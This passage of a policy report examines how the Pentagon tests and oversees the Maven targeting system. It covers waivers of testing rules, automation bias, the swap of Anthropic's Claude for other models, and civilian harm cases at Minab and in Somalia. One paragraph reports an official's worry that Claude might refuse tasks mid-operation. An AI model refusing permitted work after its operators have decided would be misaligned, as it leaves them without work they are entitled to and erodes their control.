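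| Principles, equitable: steps against unintended bias | Developers retrained models for Ukraine | Scores by terrain, season and type of object |
| Principles, traceable: auditable data and methods | NGA has criteria for model cards | The completed cards; a formal process for standardizing AI, which inspectors found lacking in 2026 |
| Principles, reliable: lifelong testing within defined uses | NGA has accredited one Maven model; exercises test the wider system | Error rates; defined uses for the language models |
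| Principles, governable: ability to switch off | Soldiers have switched off algorithms that were losing accuracy | Whether the software warns users when accuracy falls |
| Directive: realistic tests against an adapting enemy | Live-fire exercises | Results against decoys, camouflage and jamming |
| Directive: fast reprogramming, then retesting | Overnight retraining in 2022 | Test results for the retrained versions |
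| Directive: senior review, or a documented exemption | Officials describe MSS as decision support | The Pentagon's formal classification of MSS |
| Declaration: training against automation bias | NGA's responsible AI course | Share of MSS users trained; effect on errors caught |
| Declaration: senior oversight of high-consequence AI | The deputy secretary's March 2026 order on MSS | What senior officials check before a new version enters use |

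Every row includes something from Maven, usually a procedure or an episode. The gaps in the last column are mostly measurements. Classified files may contain many of them, so their absence from the public record is not evidence that Maven breaks the rules, but outsiders cannot confirm that it follows them.

### The 2026 push for speed

Hegseth's January strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two of its measures directly concern Maven.

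CDAO must set up a delivery schedule with AI suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. The strategy's wording is a little softer, because the schedule must make deployment possible but does not force a commander to use an untested model. But the strategy also makes speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models, so suppliers and program offices have a strong reason to meet the deadline. Thirty days may be enough to rerun automated tests, but it leaves little time for a field exercise with the soldiers who will use the model. Maven's developers worked to a 90-day exercise cycle.

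The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, and has authority "to waive non-statutory requirements". Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy makes no exception for targeting software or weapons, so it appears to let the board waive NGA's accreditation scheme, any testing rule CDAO has written for itself, and the testing section of Directive 3000.09, which the directive's own waiver clause doesn't cover. It is unknown whether the board has waived anything for Maven.

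NSPM-11 restores some of the emphasis on testing. It makes assurance one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability, and calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". It also sets a 120-day deadline, 3 October 2026, for standardized testing methods, and calls for an AI test range if Congress funds one. Officials may keep the methods classified, and whether they met the deadline is unconfirmed.

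Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. They are right about the money. On responsibility they are only partly right, because the memorandum assigns the testing methods to the secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Those officials have to write the methods. The memorandum does not say who will check that a program like MSS has used them. (Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline to the memorandum, but its public text says only "without delay". The 30 days come from the January strategy.)

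### What the board cannot waive

The board cannot override statutes, so the duties Congress wrote into law are the firmest. Few of them concern the accuracy of targeting software.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains a provision that refers to the directive by name. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, records that the Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The provision does not stop the deputy secretary from granting a waiver. If the board used its own authority under the January strategy to set aside a test, the Pentagon could also argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that it need not notify Congress.

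Section 1533 of the same act is more closely related to testing. It orders the department to form a team from several offices to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The board cannot cancel that work, but the act lets the team decide most of what the framework contains.

An older law, section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, requires operational testing before a major defense acquisition program goes beyond low-rate production. Congress wrote it with ships and aircraft in mind. The law would apply to MSS only if MSS were a major defense acquisition program, and in August the Pentagon was still deciding how to structure the program.

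The defense bill for fiscal 2027 could change current policy considerably. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would require systems to let people intervene and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

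If those rules became law and covered MSS, the board could no longer waive them, and investigators could trace a bad strike to the detection that started it. Whether the rules cover MSS would again depend on their definitions. Enforcement would depend partly on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester. The draft makes the director responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The provisions were still committee text in July, and it is unconfirmed whether they have survived into a final act.

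## Arguments over whether the testing is adequate

US policy leaves most decisions about testing Maven to the Pentagon. The public argument is about whether those decisions are good enough for software that helps choose targets.

### Can people still check the machine?

A senior targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each decision instead of two minutes. The figures are one officer's estimate, and the Pentagon has not published how many errors its reviewers catch at either speed.

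The journalist Katrina Manson accepts that commanders make the final decision, but she worries that the work leading up to it now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check, according to GZERO Media (2026). She says language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get a fifth as much attention as before.

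Research on automation bias supports part of this worry. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the study can't provide an error rate for trained targeting staff. Kahn later wrote *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) with Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita at Georgetown. Its cases include the Army's Patriot air-defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although it had human operators. The paper concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. Probasco also wrote the most favorable detailed study of Maven,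 so this worry is not limited to the program's opponents.

The best reply comes from Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, who said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If Maven does the gathering, a reviewer can spend less total time on a target but more time thinking about it. The targeting officer, who now has 45 seconds instead of two minutes, has less time for judgment if he used to spend more than 45 seconds on it, even if Maven does everything else. If he used to spend only 20 seconds on it, he may now have more.

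CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, because its interface lets people validate the machine's labels. But being able to check the labels doesn't show how well people do it.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts planning from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar sells the software, and he was talking about planning, much of which was probably clerical. Other staff may also have vetted the targets beforehand. Even so, his figures suggest that much of the time saved has gone into planning strikes faster rather than examining each one more closely.

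### Language models and the replacement of Claude

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's practice of testing a system once and then deploying it permanently cannot work for language models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025, in which models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Suppliers have since replaced those models. The benchmark also made them answer from memory, whereas MSS users can give a model documents to work from. There is no public error rate for the models now in MSS, and the HalluLens results are weak evidence that they are either reliable or unreliable.

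Constant change in the models is easier to deal with than the variety of tasks, because many of the tasks have no set of correct answers to test against. On a classified network, the Pentagon can test one version of a model and keep using it until the next has passed the same tests. Maven's vision models change often too.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raises a security problem that accuracy tests can miss. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that the military may need to keep its AI separate from those models. A model could still pass an ordinary test if an enemy had planted data that made it fail only on a rare phrase.

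These problems arose in practice in 2026, when the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from Maven. Anthropic had insisted that its contract rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It held that once the military buys a tool, the military's own standards and procedures determine how to use it, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official also said the two limits had large gray areas, negotiating individual uses was unworkable, and Claude might unexpectedly block an application.

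The worry about unexpected refusals is serious, because a tool that stops mid-operation is also unreliable. But under the Pentagon's position, the main safeguard is its own standards and procedures, and it has not published the ones it applies to language models in Maven. Neither of Anthropic's limits appears to have barred the work Claude did in MSS, as officials describe it. The Pentagon still designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

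Replacing Claude took more than installing another model. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that MSS used multiple prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's Claude code. Another model may answer the same prompts less carefully. Scientific American pointed out that models fail in different ways, so reviewers who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would have to learn to spot different ones. Sankar says the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build applications choose among them. If users could choose any of four models for each of 20 workflows, testers would have 80 combinations to check.

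Little public information is available about the retesting. In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said starting the transition would take more than a month (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If the June and September accounts are both right, some of the testing and the switch in Maven were probably only weeks apart.

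Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster". Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Stanley has credited a government version of Grok, working through Maven, with helping to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These statements concern user satisfaction, continuity and output, and a model that was fluent and fast but often wrong could do well on all three, at least for a while. The Pentagon may have run a thorough comparison in secret, but none of these statements describes one.

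### Who does the testing

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The staff cut at the central testing office can reasonably be defended, because the armed services run most tests themselves and a central office that asks for more data can delay a useful system by months. It's also unclear how much the office did on Maven, so outsiders can't say that the cut removed a check on the program. But the cut left fewer independent people who could check the software as its use spread.

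Kane and Chaudhry argue more broadly that evaluation has not kept pace with adoption. On 1 May 2026 the department went from one authorized supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, but they say it did not expand its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match. They do not oppose rapid adoption, and they call the removal of older barriers long overdue. They argue partly that poor testing will slow adoption, because soldiers who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. They also note that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects.

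Michael justifies adding suppliers by saying that depending on one was a mistake. If that company had fallen behind, he said, the military would have been stuck with an inferior model. He is right about the risk, but each new supplier also means more testing. In his strategy, Hegseth openly accepts some of the resulting danger because he considers moving too slowly worse.

Michael's position is a weak point in the department's case. His office authorizes MSS, and the board that can waive testing rules reports to him. He is also the official telling reporters that the new models are better. He may well be right, but an independent tester's findings would be more convincing.

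The department has also cut staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and only a handful of positions came back during the Iran campaign, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of reporting that draws on ProPublica. These staff don't test software, but they do some of the human checking that officials cite when asked about the software's mistakes.

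### How much has to be secret

Some of Maven's test results clearly need to stay secret. If the models missed most launchers under a certain camouflage net, an enemy could learn from the published result which net to buy. Even a separate score for the models' performance in snow would help Russia plan.

The same reasoning is much weaker for other facts, such as whether anyone retested the MSS workflows after they stopped using Claude, or whether the testers worked for the program they were testing. In November the Pentagon would not confirm who directs MSS. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail", and a former military official called transparency "a must" because the military now relies on Maven so widely.

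Defenders can answer that Congress and the inspectors general have people with security clearances who can read material the public can't. This oversight works well if those people ask for the error rates. The inspectors' published findings on Maven deal with its management, and there is no public sign that a congressional committee has reviewed its accuracy in combat.

Some of the missing evidence may not exist even in classified files. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student, died in Iraq in the US strikes of February 2024, for which Central Command used computer vision to narrow down targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that the military says it cannot know whether AI assisted the strike that led to his death. A spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes relied on machine-learning algorithms. The only established link between Maven and his death is its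 use somewhere in the operation. If the spokesperson was right, the military can't calculate how often Maven-assisted strikes in that operation went wrong, because it doesn't know which strikes those were. The Maven Smart System may keep better records now.

### What to compare Maven with

Supporters say Maven should be compared with people working without it, who also misread images and lose documents. This is the right standard, but the public data don't settle whether Maven does better. In the 2024 figures, soldiers recognized tanks more accurately than the models, whose accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions, according to Military Times. NGA now says its models match or beat people. Neither comparison measures civilian harm, or how a person using Maven compares with a person working alone.

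They also point to the danger of delay. A launcher that Maven finds ten minutes sooner may never fire, which could save soldiers and civilians, though the Pentagon has not published an estimate of how many attacks Maven has prevented. But faster targeting also allows more strikes. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong thing, 100 strikes produce one mistake and 1,000 produce ten. A force that strikes ten times as often must cut its error rate to a tenth to avoid making more mistakes, unless the faster campaign ends the war sooner.

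The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures for the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after.

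| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher rate.

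Maven may not have caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a strict standard for strikes there. Shabibi acknowledges such factors and says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The models used were also Maven's first. The figures are a good reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer in its early years, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous.

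One strike in Syria is much more clearly connected to Maven. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle in the village of Barisha that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson revealed Maven's role in her book, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) connected the attack to three men described as farm workers driving home. It killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

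If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat. A standard vision test that counts only correct labels would score this as a success, even though the attack might not have happened without the detection.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts reach 175. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

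An analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019. The note went unseen, and the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times account that The Decoder summarizes. The formal investigation began in March. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not released the findings or directly accepted blame.

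Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, and human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This account fits the preliminary findings, but Maven may still have played a part. It suggested and ranked targets in the same campaign and could have carried the outdated record forward. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stan mentions a September Bloomberg investigation into what some Central Command staff had relied on. No published official finding establishes whether Maven caused the mistake.

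*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the school strike in Minab showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's company leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. If Semafor's sources are right, the Minab strike also had human reviewers, but they were working from the wrong information. Better scores for Maven's vision models would not have helped either, because the error was in a record of what the building was used for. Testers could have caught it only by checking whether the targeting system warned users about old records and showed them an analyst's correction.

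Supporters can fairly say that software is good at this kind of cross-checking. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Testers could try the new check on sites whose use has changed and count how many it flags and misses. Central Command has published no such results.
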